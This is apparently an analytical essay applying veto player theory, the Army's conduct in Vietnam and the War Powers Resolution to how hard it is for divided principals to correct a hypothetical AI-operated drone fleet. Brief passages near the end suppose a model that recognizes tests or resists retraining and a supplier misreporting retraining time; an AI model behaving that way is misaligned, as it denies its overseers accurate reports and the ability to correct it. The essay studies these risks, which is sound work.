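Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) examined unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited ministers' ability to move policy toward their parties' goals. Conley and Bekafigo's *No Irish Need Apply* (2010) examined significant Irish legislation from 1949 to 2000 and concluded that Irish party politics conflicts with basic tenets of the theory. A study cited by Angelova and colleagues, on how 17 democracies ratified 52 international labor conventions, also found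 no support for the theory.

Research on deficits and inflation may come closest to the problem of a misaligned force, because a deficit can grow without anyone voting for it, much as a fleet's readiness can drift. In the studies that Angelova and colleagues review, countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing deficit, whether high or low, and to stay near their previous level of inflation.

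### Divided government in the United States

Divided government means that no single party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It puts the American veto players further apart, so it should reduce important legislation. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) listed the landmark laws enacted between 1947 and 1990 and found no such reduction.

Tsebelis replied in his 2000 paper that the two kinds of period Mayhew compared differ less than they seem to. A senator can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end, and since 1975 it has taken three-fifths of the Senate to stop this. Tsebelis notes that after 1979 the minority party always had enough seats to block a bill, so an important bill needed some support from both parties even when one party controlled Congress and the presidency. A president of either party was unlikely to veto such a bill, and if he did, Congress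 could probably override him.

The reply is more than an excuse, because the filibuster long predates Mayhew's book and anyone applying the theory carefully should have taken it into account. Researchers could also test the reply. If it is right, divided government should still reduce the number of major laws passed through procedures that senators cannot filibuster, such as budget reconciliation.

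But Tsebelis made the argument after seeing Mayhew's result, and he concedes that the theory's reasoning closely resembles that of the scholars who had expected divided government to reduce legislation. If Mayhew had found a reduction, it would have counted in the theory's favor. Mayhew's laws start in 1947, but Tsebelis's seat count starts in 1979, so most of the period needs a separate explanation.

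Mayhew may have found no effect because he added together two series of laws that behave differently over time. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000) argued this in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* after reanalyzing his data. The first series consists of laws that observers considered landmarks when they passed, and divided government reduced these by about 30 percent. The second consists of laws that only later writers recognized as landmarks, and these became more common under divided government. Howell and colleagues think the first series better measures how productive Congress was.

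They then sorted all 17,663 public laws enacted from 1945 to 1994 by importance. Divided government again reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent. It had no substantive effect on laws of moderate importance and increased the number of trivial ones.

That pattern fits the basic theory well, since the theory concerns significant changes. It fits Tsebelis's reply less well, because he used the filibuster to explain why there was no drop. Both could be partly right if the filibuster forces some cooperation between the parties and a hostile president makes agreement harder still. But this is not a very demanding test of the theory, since it can accommodate both a drop and no drop.

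The increase in trivial laws also suggests that counting software updates could overstate how easy an AI force is to correct. Divided principals might approve dozens of small patches a year while leaving the worst fault unfixed.

### A change of voting rule in Europe

Most of these studies compare governments that differ in many ways besides their veto players. Tsebelis's European example comes closer to isolating the effect of the voting rule, because the rule changed while the member states stayed the same.

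The Council of Ministers, where the governments of the European Community made laws, could decide many questions by qualified majority, but an agreement called the Luxembourg compromise had made unanimity the norm, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, brought qualified majority voting into real use, and the Council became a single collective veto player. The Community then passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years.

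The timing is suggestive, but the governments adopted the Act because they already wanted a single market, and that wish could explain some of the laws as well as the new rule. A stronger test would compare single-market measures with measures on subjects such as taxation, which still required unanimity.

All twelve governments had to ratify the Act, and each knew when it did so that the others might later outvote it. The principals of an AI force might find such a bargain easiest to accept before anyone knows which way the force will drift.

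### Civil wars

Cunningham (2006) applied the theory to civil wars in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, arguing that they last longer when more actors must approve a settlement. He tested this with monthly data on the parties to civil wars since World War II. He later expanded the work into a book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, which analyzes more than 200 wars. His main estimate is that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to the summary of *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), a chapter of the book.

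This effect is much larger than the one in labor law, though it concerns unusually long wars, so the baseline may be low. Wars with many factions may also differ in other ways, such as taking place in weaker states. A long war also has more time to produce new factions, so duration could be increasing the number of veto players rather than the reverse. Monthly data help with this problem because they let researchers count the parties at each stage of a war.

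Cunningham gives several reasons why extra veto players prolong a war. Fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone, as in Tsebelis's geometry. Bargaining also becomes harder, because each party knows less about what the rest would accept and alliances shift during the talks. Every party also has a reason to hold out, since the last to sign can ask for the most.

These bargaining problems give reason to doubt that principals will always fix a fault they all dislike. A civil war harms nearly everyone in it, and in the simple spatial model the parties should find a settlement they all prefer, but they often fail to for years. A force's principals could similarly agree that its drones must stop ignoring orders to return, but lose months while each waits for the others to pay for the repair. Civil wars are an extreme comparison, though, because a faction that lays down its weapons may be destroyed,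 while a government that accepts a retrained drone fleet risks much less.

### Ganghof's objections

Ganghof's review names three problems that anyone testing the theory has to solve: identifying the veto players, measuring what they want, and deciding whether they are equivalent.

German tax policy shows why veto players can be hard to identify. Tsebelis expects the parties that appoint constitutional judges to choose people whose views lie among their own, in which case the parties absorb the court and it does not count as a separate veto player. Ganghof points out that the parties and judges share the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties keep favoring exceptions because they must also raise revenue and win elections. The judges have to consider what is legally defensible, and the court became a crucial veto player. Technical reviewers of an AI force could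 likewise share their principals' goals and still reject the correction the principals want.

Measurement is a problem because researchers usually know a party's general outlook but have to guess what it wants on a particular bill. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Hallerberg and Basinger found that those with several veto players cut theirs by less. Tsebelis observed that the left-wing governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's. Ganghof thinks finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If so, the other veto players probably had too, and the number of veto players should hardly have mattered. Australia's government faced an additional veto player, the Senate, and still made large cuts.

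Equivalence is a problem because two actors with the same formal veto may use it differently. An opposition party may reject a bill it mildly prefers to the status quo because passing it would help the government win the next election. Ganghof expresses this as a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the status quo's distance from that ideal. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always one.

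C wanted the drone fleet at 8, so when it was at 10, C accepted anything above 6. With a ratio of 0.6 instead of one, C would accept nothing below 6.8, and A would get a smaller correction. C might take this position if its voters disliked seeing it give in to A.

A small party in the Australian Senate has no prospect of forming a government, so it gains little by making one fail. A large opposition party in its place might block far more. Ganghof and Eppner make a similar argument in *Equilibrium Veto Players* (2016), using evidence from 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, where institutions with equal formal vetoes constrained governments to different degrees.

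The status quo is also hard to locate. Angelova and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to place a whole body of existing law on the same scale as a party's position, so they used the average position of the governments of the previous four years instead. This is a rough substitute, and all of the theory's geometry depends on where the status quo is.

Researchers have so many choices that they can easily find support for the theory. Ganghof notes that published indices include between two and ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one is likely to correlate with any given outcome. He also doubts that the 1999 test could have refuted the theory, because he suspects readers would have blamed a failure on the crude left–right ratings. He concludes that the theory may be better seen as a coherent framework than as something researchers can test directly.

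### Predicting the behavior of a new institution

Tsebelis's more recent work on constitutions makes a narrower prediction that is easier to check. He compared amendment rules and amendments in 94 democracies. According to PoliSciData's summary, a country needs low constitutional rigidity to make significant amendments, but low rigidity does not guarantee them. In his latest book, *Changing the Rules*, he defends this approach against scholars who attribute amendments more to a country's political culture than to its rules.

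A forecast for an AI force should probably take the same one-sided form. If principals whose aims are far apart must each approve a major correction, and none can get around the others, they are likely to make fewer major corrections than a single principal would. The evidence gives reasonable support for expecting fewer corrections, but not for estimating how many fewer.

Another limitation is that most of the researchers counted changes without asking whether the changes were needed. A united government may pass more laws, but that does not show that it fixes more of its mistakes.

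A forecaster should find out whether any principal can act alone before counting vetoes. In the computer simulation in *Veto players in presidential regimes* (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga 2009), a president's power to issue decrees was a key influence on policy stability, while the number of parties had mixed effects.

An AI force might be easier to study than a parliament. Engineers could measure how ready each software version is to engage, which would locate the status quo directly. If each principal also recorded its preferred level of readiness before deployment, an outside observer could predict which corrections the principals would block and then check whether they did.

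## Divided civilian control and military change: the US Army in Vietnam and the British Army in Malaya

The studies of lawmaking end when a law passes. After a military force's principals decide on a change, the force still has to make it, and it may carry on as before instead. The political scientist Deborah Avant examined this problem in a 1993 article, "The Institutional Sources of Military Doctrine", and a book, *Political Institutions and Military Change* (Avant, 1994). She asked why the US Army fought a largely conventional war in Vietnam even though President Kennedy had told it to prepare for a different kind. The British Army, by her account, had adapted to guerrillas in both the Boer War (1899–1902) and the Malayan Emergency (1948–1960).

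The different kind of war was counterinsurgency, or fighting guerrillas who live among civilians and depend on their support. It involves police work, political reform and protecting villages as well as combat. Avant argues that the two armies differed because the British Army answered to one set of civilians, while the US Army answered to two.

### How divided control changes what officers expect

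Avant treats officers as agents of civilian leaders, who are in turn agents of the voters. Officers have aims of their own, such as a larger budget for their service, and they know more about their work than the civilians do. According to Zisk's 1995 review of *Political Institutions and Military Change*, Avant argues that an army's willingness to innovate depends on its officers' career incentives. Officers will do what civilians want if they expect to be rewarded for it.

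Those expectations depend on who controls budgets and careers. A British cabinet normally has a majority in Parliament, so it controls both. It can dismiss or pass over a general who ignores it, and the general cannot appeal to a rival branch of government. Officers who know this try to work out what the cabinet wants before it has to insist.

In the United States, the president commands the Army, but Congress funds it and the Senate confirms senior promotions. In a chapter for *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future* (Davis, 1996), Avant described two ways this weakens civilian control. One is that the president and Congress sometimes want different things, and the military sides with whichever is closer to its own view. After the Civil War, for example, military leaders sided with Congress because both wanted a more active policy of reconstruction in the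 South.

More often, Avant argues, the two branches agree on the goal but distrust each other's ways of supervising the military. Congress broadly supported Kennedy's policy of "flexible response", which meant preparing for smaller wars as well as nuclear war. But many members disliked how his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, oversaw the services. In her view, this dispute left the Army freer to decide what Kennedy's call for counterinsurgency required.

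This adds a problem missing from the drone fleet example, where principals who agreed on a correction got it. Suppose instead that the fleet has drifted to a readiness of 10 and all three principals vote to lower it to 7. A wants its own inspectors to read the firing logs, but C refuses to let them see its sensor data. The people who run the fleet will then decide what a readiness of 7 means in practice.

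Avant also expects divided control to make officers cautious. If one part of Congress will punish generals for casualties and another for high costs, they have good reason to take small steps and document each one. She thinks this caution can be useful, because reluctant generals may make civilians think twice about a war that the public won't support for long.

### What Kennedy asked for

Kennedy began promoting counterinsurgency within two weeks of taking office. According to *Instruments of Statecraft*, an early directive added about 3,000 men to the Army's Special Forces and $19 million to their budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* counts 23 presidential memoranda on the subject. In January 1962 he created the Special Group (Counterinsurgency), a committee that met weekly and included the attorney general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff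 and the head of the CIA. That August he approved a government-wide doctrine stating that "the ultimate and decisive target is the people".

This policy needed many people to cooperate. Army leaders had to change how they trained and promoted soldiers, and Congress had to provide the money. The ambassador in Saigon, the CIA and the foreign aid agency had to share authority with the military. The South Vietnamese government had to reform itself and accept the arming of minorities it distrusted.

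### What the Army did

The Army complied in its manuals of 1962 and 1963, which called for small, decentralized operations, close work with the police and a detailed knowledge of local society. *First War Syndrome* (Long, 2010) found that the Army's actual operations bore little resemblance to these manuals. The Army's chief of staff, George Decker, said that "any good soldier can handle guerrillas". The Joint Chiefs would not place the senior general in Vietnam under the ambassador. American advisers trained South Vietnamese troops mainly for conventional battle.

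One program did follow the doctrine at first. In 1961 the CIA and a small Special Forces team began arming villagers in the Central Highlands, training them to defend their homes, and providing them with medical care. By April 1962 the program covered 28 villages. The regular military command then took over the program and expanded it quickly, while the quality of the training fell. The soldiers and villagers remained, but by the end of 1964 the Army was using the camps mainly as bases for offensive raids, the kind of war it preferred.

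After US combat troops arrived in 1965, most Army units looked for large enemy formations and tried to destroy them with artillery and air power. Their commanders counted enemy dead and the days each battalion spent in the field, excluding days spent on pacification, the work of securing and winning over villages. Officers could see that pacification would help their careers less than fighting large enemy units.

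Senior officers who wanted a different approach had little success. In 1965 Harold Johnson, a later chief of staff, ordered a study of the war, but it recommended much of what the Army's manuals already said. The general nominally in charge of the study refused to sign it.

Creighton Abrams, who took command in Vietnam in 1968, also wanted to change the approach. Julian Ewell, one of his division commanders, reportedly protested that he had made his "entire career and reputation by going 180 degrees counter to orders such as this". Ewell's division then ran a six-month operation in the Mekong Delta and claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, which suggests that many of the dead were civilians. Abrams praised Ewell and promoted him to command a corps.

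### Culture and the Army's idea of war

Other scholars explain the same behavior without giving Congress much weight. Andrew Krepinevich argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the Army had a fixed idea of war, which he called the "Army Concept". Under this concept, the Army expected to fight another conventional army and relied on heavy firepower to keep its own casualties down. *Learning to Forget*, a history of how the Army later interpreted Vietnam, groups him with several writers who believe a fuller commitment to counterinsurgency could have changed the war's outcome.

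This idea shaped how the Army used helicopters. According to Long, the Army developed its helicopter tactics to scatter and regroup troops on a nuclear battlefield in Europe, and planners assumed that the same mobility would help against guerrillas. In Vietnam, helicopters carried soldiers from large bases to remote areas for a few hours or days and then took them back, so the soldiers had little contact with the villagers they were supposed to protect.

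In *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife*, Nagl compares Vietnam with Malaya and concludes that organizational culture determined which army could learn. The British Army had spent much of its history policing colonies, so its officers were used to small operations and to working with civil officials. They learned quickly from their mistakes in Malaya. The US Army treated Vietnam as a conventional war.

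Long also favors a cultural explanation. He traces an army's culture to a formative "first war", whose lessons the army builds into its staff colleges and passes on for generations. For the US Army, this was the Civil War, fought with mass armies and heavy firepower.

*Managing Global Counterinsurgency* (2012) disputes Krepinevich's account of what Kennedy wanted, arguing that his policy was to help other governments fight their own insurgents with advice, training, police programs and aid. The doctrine of 1962 did not provide for a large American ground force and warned that too prominent an American role could backfire. Kennedy never asked the Army to secure Vietnamese villages with hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, so its methods after 1965 are poor evidence that it defied him, and its conduct as an adviser before 1965 is better evidence.

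### How well did Britain adapt?

Britain's record in Malaya is less impressive than the comparison suggests. For roughly the first two years, the army often sent large formations through the jungle and found few guerrillas. Britain did not adopt a coordinated plan until 1950. The plan moved about half a million rural people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded settlements where they could not easily supply the guerrillas with food. Britain did not put one man, Gerald Templer, in charge of both the civil government and the military campaign until 1952, nearly four years into the war. The United States put its civilian pacification programs under a single manager in 1967, about two years after its combat troops arrived, although he had little say over how the Army fought.

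Malaya was also an easier case. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Britain was the sovereign power there and that the insurgents had no significant outside support. In South Vietnam, the Americans needed the consent of another government. The CIA had to bargain with the president's brother before it could arm the highland villagers, and tensions between those villagers and Saigon helped wreck the program. This fits veto player theory reasonably well, but it suggests that the division between Washington and Saigon may have mattered more than the one between Kennedy and Congress.

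The British Army may not have changed very much. Long found that it used small units and worked closely with local forces in Kenya in the 1950s, and again in Iraq after 2003. The approach failed around Basra, where the British could not find suitable local partners. Because the army fought in much the same way for fifty years, it may already have had habits that suited Malaya.

An army that adapts readily to civilian wishes can still be inhumane, because it will carry out its principals' bad decisions as well as their good ones. In the Boer War, the British burned farms and confined civilians in camps where tens of thousands died.

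### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Comparing two countries across three wars cannot settle the question, because Britain and the United States differed in their colonial experience as well as in their constitutions. Long therefore looked for more specific evidence. He argued that if Avant is right, there should be signs of the Army playing Congress off against the president, and that a major congressional inquiry critical of the push for counterinsurgency would strongly support her argument.

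Long found that Congress was supportive. Kennedy's party controlled it, and the chairmen of the armed services committees backed both Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson. Congress's main complaint about strategy was that the United States should bomb North Vietnam more heavily to shorten the war. Long also quotes Avant's admission that "Congress seems to have had little active role in the story."

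Avant could reply that Congress may have shaped the Army's promotion system and budget long before Vietnam, and that officers may have expected its protection without asking for it. Such influence would leave few records because nobody would need to carry out a threat. But this reply makes her theory much harder to test. It also brings her explanation closer to a cultural one, since in both cases old institutions produced officers who thought in a certain way.

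Divided control in Washington cannot on its own explain why the US Army and the Marines fought differently in Vietnam, since both served under the same president and Congress. Their counterinsurgency manuals were also very similar, but the Marines put small units into villages alongside local militia. Long compares the two services in Quang Ngai province, where the Marines operated in 1966 and 1967 and the Army then took over. They fought differently there even though the terrain and the local government were the same.

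However, the Marines had their own commandant and promotion system, so their officers may have faced different incentives. The Marines may also have been less committed to counterinsurgency than Long suggests. *Missed Opportunities* (Packard 2025) reviews a long disagreement among historians. Some hold that almost no senior Marine general embraced counterinsurgency in the Kennedy years and that the Corps considered it the Army's job.

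The resistance to Johnson and Abrams is a problem for Avant's theory, because both were Army commanders who could reward different behavior without permission from Congress. A cultural explanation fits better, though Ewell's promotion suggests that incentives mattered too. Rosol, in a University of Chicago dissertation on counterinsurgency, describes a similar problem inside armies: commanders depend on subordinate units to take on dangerous work. Rosol also objects that theories based on an army's formative wars cannot explain why its performance changes during a single campaign. The same objection applies to Avant, since the British constitution did not change between 1948 and 1952.

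A better test would change one cause at a time. If the president and Congress jointly tied promotion to success in pacification, Avant would expect officers to adjust fairly quickly, while Nagl and Krepinevich would expect the old habits to last much longer. A British army trained mainly for tank warfare should adapt easily to fighting guerrillas if Avant is right, and struggle if Nagl is right.

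On present evidence, the Army's habits and internal rewards probably explain more of its conduct in Vietnam than the division between the president and Congress does. If so, a force with a single principal could be nearly as hard to correct as one with several.

### Military doctrine and trained behavior

Training shapes an AI model's behavior in a way that partly resembles how promotion shapes an officer's. Developers score the model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the developers of the patrol drones gave points for stopping hostile boats and deducted none for firing on fishing boats. If the principals later wrote a rule protecting fishing boats, the drones might still fire on them. The rule would then be a poor guide to the drones' behavior, as the Army's manuals were to what its battalions did in Vietnam.

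An AI model resembles Avant's officers less once its training ends. Officers respond to rewards they expect, so a credible new promotion rule can change their conduct before anyone is promoted under it. A fielded model with fixed parameters keeps its behavior after scoring stops, and a new scoring rule has no effect until someone retrains the model.

In this respect, trained behavior is closer to culture as Long describes it, since both can outlast the conditions that produced them. Long also found that culture affects an army most when information is ambiguous. Similarly, a drone might follow its new rules when a vessel is clearly marked but fall back on older patterns when it meets an unlit boat with no transponder. Tests using only clear cases would miss this.

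In other ways a model should be much easier to correct than an army. Abrams had to persuade thousands of officers, some of whom had built their careers on the old approach. A developer can install a new version on every drone within days, and the model has no career interest in keeping the old approach. Engineers can also run the same simulated patrol a thousand times before and after retraining, which nobody could do with an infantry division. These advantages would shrink if a model could recognize tests or tried to avoid retraining, because it would then have something like the private knowledge and separate aims of the officers Avant describes.

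Her theory applies more directly to the people around the model. If a navy promotes drone operators for the number of boats they intercept, the operators have a reason to loosen the drones' settings after the model is retrained to be more cautious. They could also assign the retrained drones to raids, much as the Army turned village defenders into strike forces.

For a supplier, renewing a contract is something like winning a promotion. A supplier that answers to one ministry has good reason to anticipate what that ministry wants, but one with three governments as customers can side with the one whose wishes best suit the product it already sells. If C likes the aggressive version, the supplier might tell A and B that retraining would take a year, and they would struggle to check this without their own engineers and access to the model. C could quietly accept the delay even if all three had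 voted for the correction.

Divided control could also be more dangerous with drones than with generals. In Avant's account, generals become cautious when their principals disagree because they expect to be blamed if things go wrong. Drones have no such motive, so unless the principals train or program them to hold back, or the operators restrain them, they will keep patrolling at the same readiness while the principals argue.

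## Ending a US military operation: how one court ruling added a veto player

Congress and the president also share authority over whether American forces fight at all. In 1973 Congress gave its two chambers the power to end a military operation without the president's consent. Ten years later, in a case about deportation, the Supreme Court probably took that power away, which raised the number of veto players who had to agree to end an operation from two to three. The institutions stayed the same. Few other episodes come so close to a before-and-after comparison of the effect of adding one veto player.

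### The law and the ruling

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and to withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to leave safely. Section 5(c) gave Congress a way to act sooner. If forces were fighting abroad without a declaration of war or specific authorization, the president had to remove them whenever both chambers directed it by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

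*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let a single chamber of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. A resolution under section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution does not go to the president. No court has ruled on section 5(c), and some scholars think *Chadha* does not apply to it, but Anderson (2026) reports in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that most lawyers consider it unconstitutional. Just Security's *The Court Gutted Congress's War Power. It's Time to Give It Back* argues that the Court decided *Chadha* wrongly.

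The secure way to order a withdrawal is now a joint resolution. It has the force of law, but the president can veto it. In 1983 Congress created a fast procedure for such resolutions that avoids the filibuster, but it applies only in the Senate. In the House, the Speaker and the committee chairs can usually keep a joint resolution from coming to a vote.

If every member votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators could order a withdrawal under section 5(c). Overriding a veto of a joint resolution takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president with 34 senators on his side can therefore continue an operation that the other 66 senators and the entire House want to end.

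The two chambers are unlikely to absorb this added veto player. The president who would have to sign the withdrawal usually ordered the operation, so he is among the people in Washington least likely to want it ended. The main exception is a president who inherited the war.

### Three majorities for withdrawal

Both chambers of Congress have three times passed a measure under the War Powers Resolution to end or prevent a military operation that the president wanted to be free to conduct. In 2019 they voted to end US support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. In 2020 they voted to block further action against Iran after President Trump ordered a strike that killed General Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and neither had enough support to override the veto, according to PolitiFact. The third vote came during the Iran war of 2026.

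| Measure | Senate | House | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2019 (joint resolution) | 54–46 | 247–175 | Veto; the Senate's attempt to override it failed, 53–45 |
| Iran, 2020 (joint resolution) | 55–45 | 227–186 | Veto; the Senate's attempt to override it failed, 49–44 |
| Iran, 2026 (concurrent resolution) | 50–48 | 215–208 | The president did not comply |

Each override attempt fell 13 votes short of two-thirds of the senators voting.

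The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Trump did not ask Congress to authorize the war. At first both chambers rejected war powers resolutions, the Senate by 47–53 on March 4 (JURIST, *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran*, 2026) and the House by 212–219 the next day (Worcester and Richman, *House Rejects Iran War Powers Resolution After Senate Bats It Down*, 2026). By mid-April the margin in the House had narrowed to one vote.

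Support for withdrawal grew as the war became unpopular and Trump continued it past the 60-day deadline. On June 3, the House passed a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove US forces from hostilities, except those needed to defend the United States or its allies from imminent attack. The Senate passed it 50–48 on June 23 (Zengerle, 2026). This was the first resolution under section 5(c) to pass both chambers. The House had passed similar measures on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the Senate's foreign relations committee did not send any of them to the floor.

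The White House responded that the vote had no significance, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* that Trump berated Republican senators in person the next day, and that night, to appease him, they helped defeat a similar joint resolution. Legis1 gives the count as 47–53. The House passed two more resolutions, in July and September, but the Senate rejected further measures in both months and again in November. The November vote, 48–51, came two weeks after Republicans lost the midterm elections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate Republicans reject resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war* (2026).

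### How much did the ruling matter?

The table does not establish that *Chadha* kept three operations going. For the first three months of the Iran war, neither chamber voted to end it, so it would have continued during that time under the old rule too. There is also almost no evidence from before the ruling to compare with, because Congress never used section 5(c) in the ten years when nobody had good reason to doubt its validity.

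Members might also have voted differently if their votes had been binding. A senator who dislikes a war but fears the consequences of ending it can safely support a resolution that the president will veto or ignore. The two Senate votes in June 2026 suggest that some Republicans were in this position. The first resolution passed by only two votes, and if it had clearly bound the president, he would probably have pressured these Republicans before the vote.

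In the earlier Yemen case, the United States was mostly supplying intelligence and other support, and the administration denied that this counted as hostilities. In the 2020 Iran case, the exchange of strikes was already over, so there was little to withdraw from. Even with section 5(c) intact, the president could have made the same arguments in both cases and carried on.

The ruling probably still made withdrawal harder, since requiring another approval never makes a change easier. The next Congress should provide a better test. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall far short of the votes to override a veto. If they pass a joint resolution early that year and the war continues, the president's veto will be the obvious explanation, which it was not in March 2026.

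### One actor can move the default

Software updates caused the drone fleet in the worked example to drift from 4 to 7. A president can produce the same result deliberately. The executive branch claims that the Constitution lets a president use force without Congress whenever doing so serves important national interests and the operation falls short of a "war" in nature, scope and duration. Under this view, a president can start an operation alone, but stopping it against his wishes takes two-thirds of both chambers.

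Suppose that C may raise the fleet's readiness alone in an emergency, but that lowering it again requires the agreement of all three principals. C declares an emergency and raises readiness from 4 to 8, C's ideal level. A's loss rises from 1 to 5 and B's from 1 to 3, but C vetoes every proposal to lower it. Without the emergency power, A and B would have vetoed the increase. Their vetoes protected them only while the default stayed at 4, and now that it is 8, the same requirement for agreement lets C keep it there.

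Starting an operation also changes what the other principals want. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, voted against stopping the Iran war in its first week, but he did not defend the decision to start it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump avoids Iran setback with Senate war powers vote*, he said that "setting aside how we got here, now that we're at war," an immediate withdrawal would be very dangerous for Americans. He may well have been right. Withdrawing after an attack doesn't restore the earlier peace, because the other side may retaliate.

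Tsebelis's geometry does not capture this because it treats the old policy as a point the players can return to. If C's more aggressive fleet had already sunk several boats, a neighboring navy might be on alert and looking for revenge. A might then decide that a readiness of 4 was no longer safe. C would have moved both the default and A's ideal point, and would have less need of its veto to keep the fleet at 8.

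The 60-day limit was supposed to prevent this. Like a sunset clause, it requires an operation to end if Congress does nothing. Under the law, the president is therefore the principal who needs the others' agreement, because continuing the operation requires the approval of both chambers. In practice, presidents have mostly avoided triggering the limit. Grimmett (1999), in *The War Powers Resolution*, counted 76 presidential reports to Congress in the law's first 25 years. Only one cited the provision that triggers the time limit, and that operation was already over.

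Many operations also end too quickly for any deadline to matter, so whether the law works depends mostly on the few that continue. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, cite a review of nearly 40 reports on hostilities that presidents described as responses to threats, protection of Americans or rescues. Thirty of the reports covered operations that lasted no more than two days.

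Nobody reliably enforces the deadline. Courts have usually declined to decide disputes over war powers. Anderson thinks the concurrent resolution of June 2026 could make judges more willing, because some courts have said they might step in once Congress and the president reach a "constitutional impasse". The advocacy group NIAC Action has sued to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*), and a senior House Democrat has proposed that the House sue as well. If a judge ordered a withdrawal, Congress would not need the president's signature, but only because a court had been added to the process.

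AI-operated forces could weaken the limit further. The executive branch holds that an operation usually becomes a "war" that needs approval only when it is long and substantial and exposes American personnel to significant risk. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities, partly because US forces faced so little danger. A fleet of uncrewed drones puts hardly any personnel at risk, so by this reasoning a president could send it to fight for months without starting the clock. The principals who share control of such a force would therefore need a trigger based on what the force does to others, such as how often it fires.

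### Authorizations that outlast their wars

Presidents can also expand an operation by reinterpreting an authorization Congress has already given. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against those he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, and against anyone who harbored them. The authorization names no country and has no end date. Later administrations read it to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda. From 2014 the Obama administration relied on it to fight the Islamic State, a group that had publicly broken with al-Qaeda.

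The extension took effect without a vote, much as the tribunal in the worked example could adopt any reading of the rules that at least one veto player would defend. Congress could have overruled the president's reading only with a new law, which he could have vetoed. Many members also wanted to fight the Islamic State and were probably glad not to have to vote on it.

The 2002 authorization was narrower, permitting force to defend the United States against the threat from Iraq and to enforce United Nations resolutions about Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government fell the next year, but the authorization stayed in force. The Obama administration cited it as an additional basis for fighting the Islamic State, and the Trump administration cited it for the strike on Soleimani.

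In 2017 the Senate voted 61–36 to set aside a proposal to end both authorizations after six months, and in 2023 it rejected repeal of the 2001 authorization by 86 votes to 9. The 2002 authorization had far fewer defenders. Both chambers voted to repeal it, the House in June 2021 and the Senate in March 2023, but the votes fell in different Congresses, so neither became law, as JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) explains.

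Congress finally repealed the 2002 Iraq War authorization, along with the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War, in the annual defense act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Roll Call (2025) reports that the Senate agreed to the repeal by unanimous consent and that Trump, who had threatened to veto a similar repeal in his first term, made no public comment. According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, the repeal of the 1991 authorization took one sentence in a 3,086-page bill, and the last war authorization Congress had repealed was the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which had authorized the Vietnam War. The act left the 2001 authorization in place.

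So a correction that all the veto players could accept still took more than twenty years, and it passed as part of a bill that the president needed. Tsebelis's theory allows for this delay, since agreement only makes change possible, but does not explain it. Inattention probably explains much of it, because an obsolete permission does little harm until a president finds a new use for it.

The repeal also did little to restrain the president. Task & Purpose predicted that it would not affect his ability to send troops into combat, and ten weeks after signing it, Trump attacked Iran without any authorization. The equivalent for an AI force would be principals agreeing to delete a targeting rule that the drones no longer use while keeping the rule that leads to most of their shots.

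### The power to refuse money

Defenders of the present system can reply that Congress does not need section 5(c) because it controls the money. The president cannot fight a war for long without funding, and Congress can withhold it by doing nothing. Just Security points out that a supplemental funding bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block new money, while ending a war over the president's veto takes 67. The 47 senators who voted against the Iran war in March were enough to block a funding bill but 20 short of overriding a veto.

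This reply has some force, but only for new money, where deadlock works against the president. Cutting off money that Congress has already granted requires another law, which the president can veto. The Pentagon can fight for months with the weapons and annual budget it already has. The White House first formally asked for extra money on June 24, almost four months into the war, when it requested $87.6 billion, mostly to replenish the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *White House asks Congress for $87.6B for Iran war* (2026). In late November the war was still going on, and the Pentagon was still seeking tens of billions of dollars.

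One reason Congress seldom refuses funds may be that the request arrives after the president has fired the missiles, so the money is for replacing them. A member who opposes the war may still want full stockpiles in case of a different one. Funding bills also combine war funding with things that members want for their own states. Few politicians want an opponent to accuse them of leaving troops without ammunition. These explanations are guesses, although Young's remark shows that at least some members reason this way about withdrawal.

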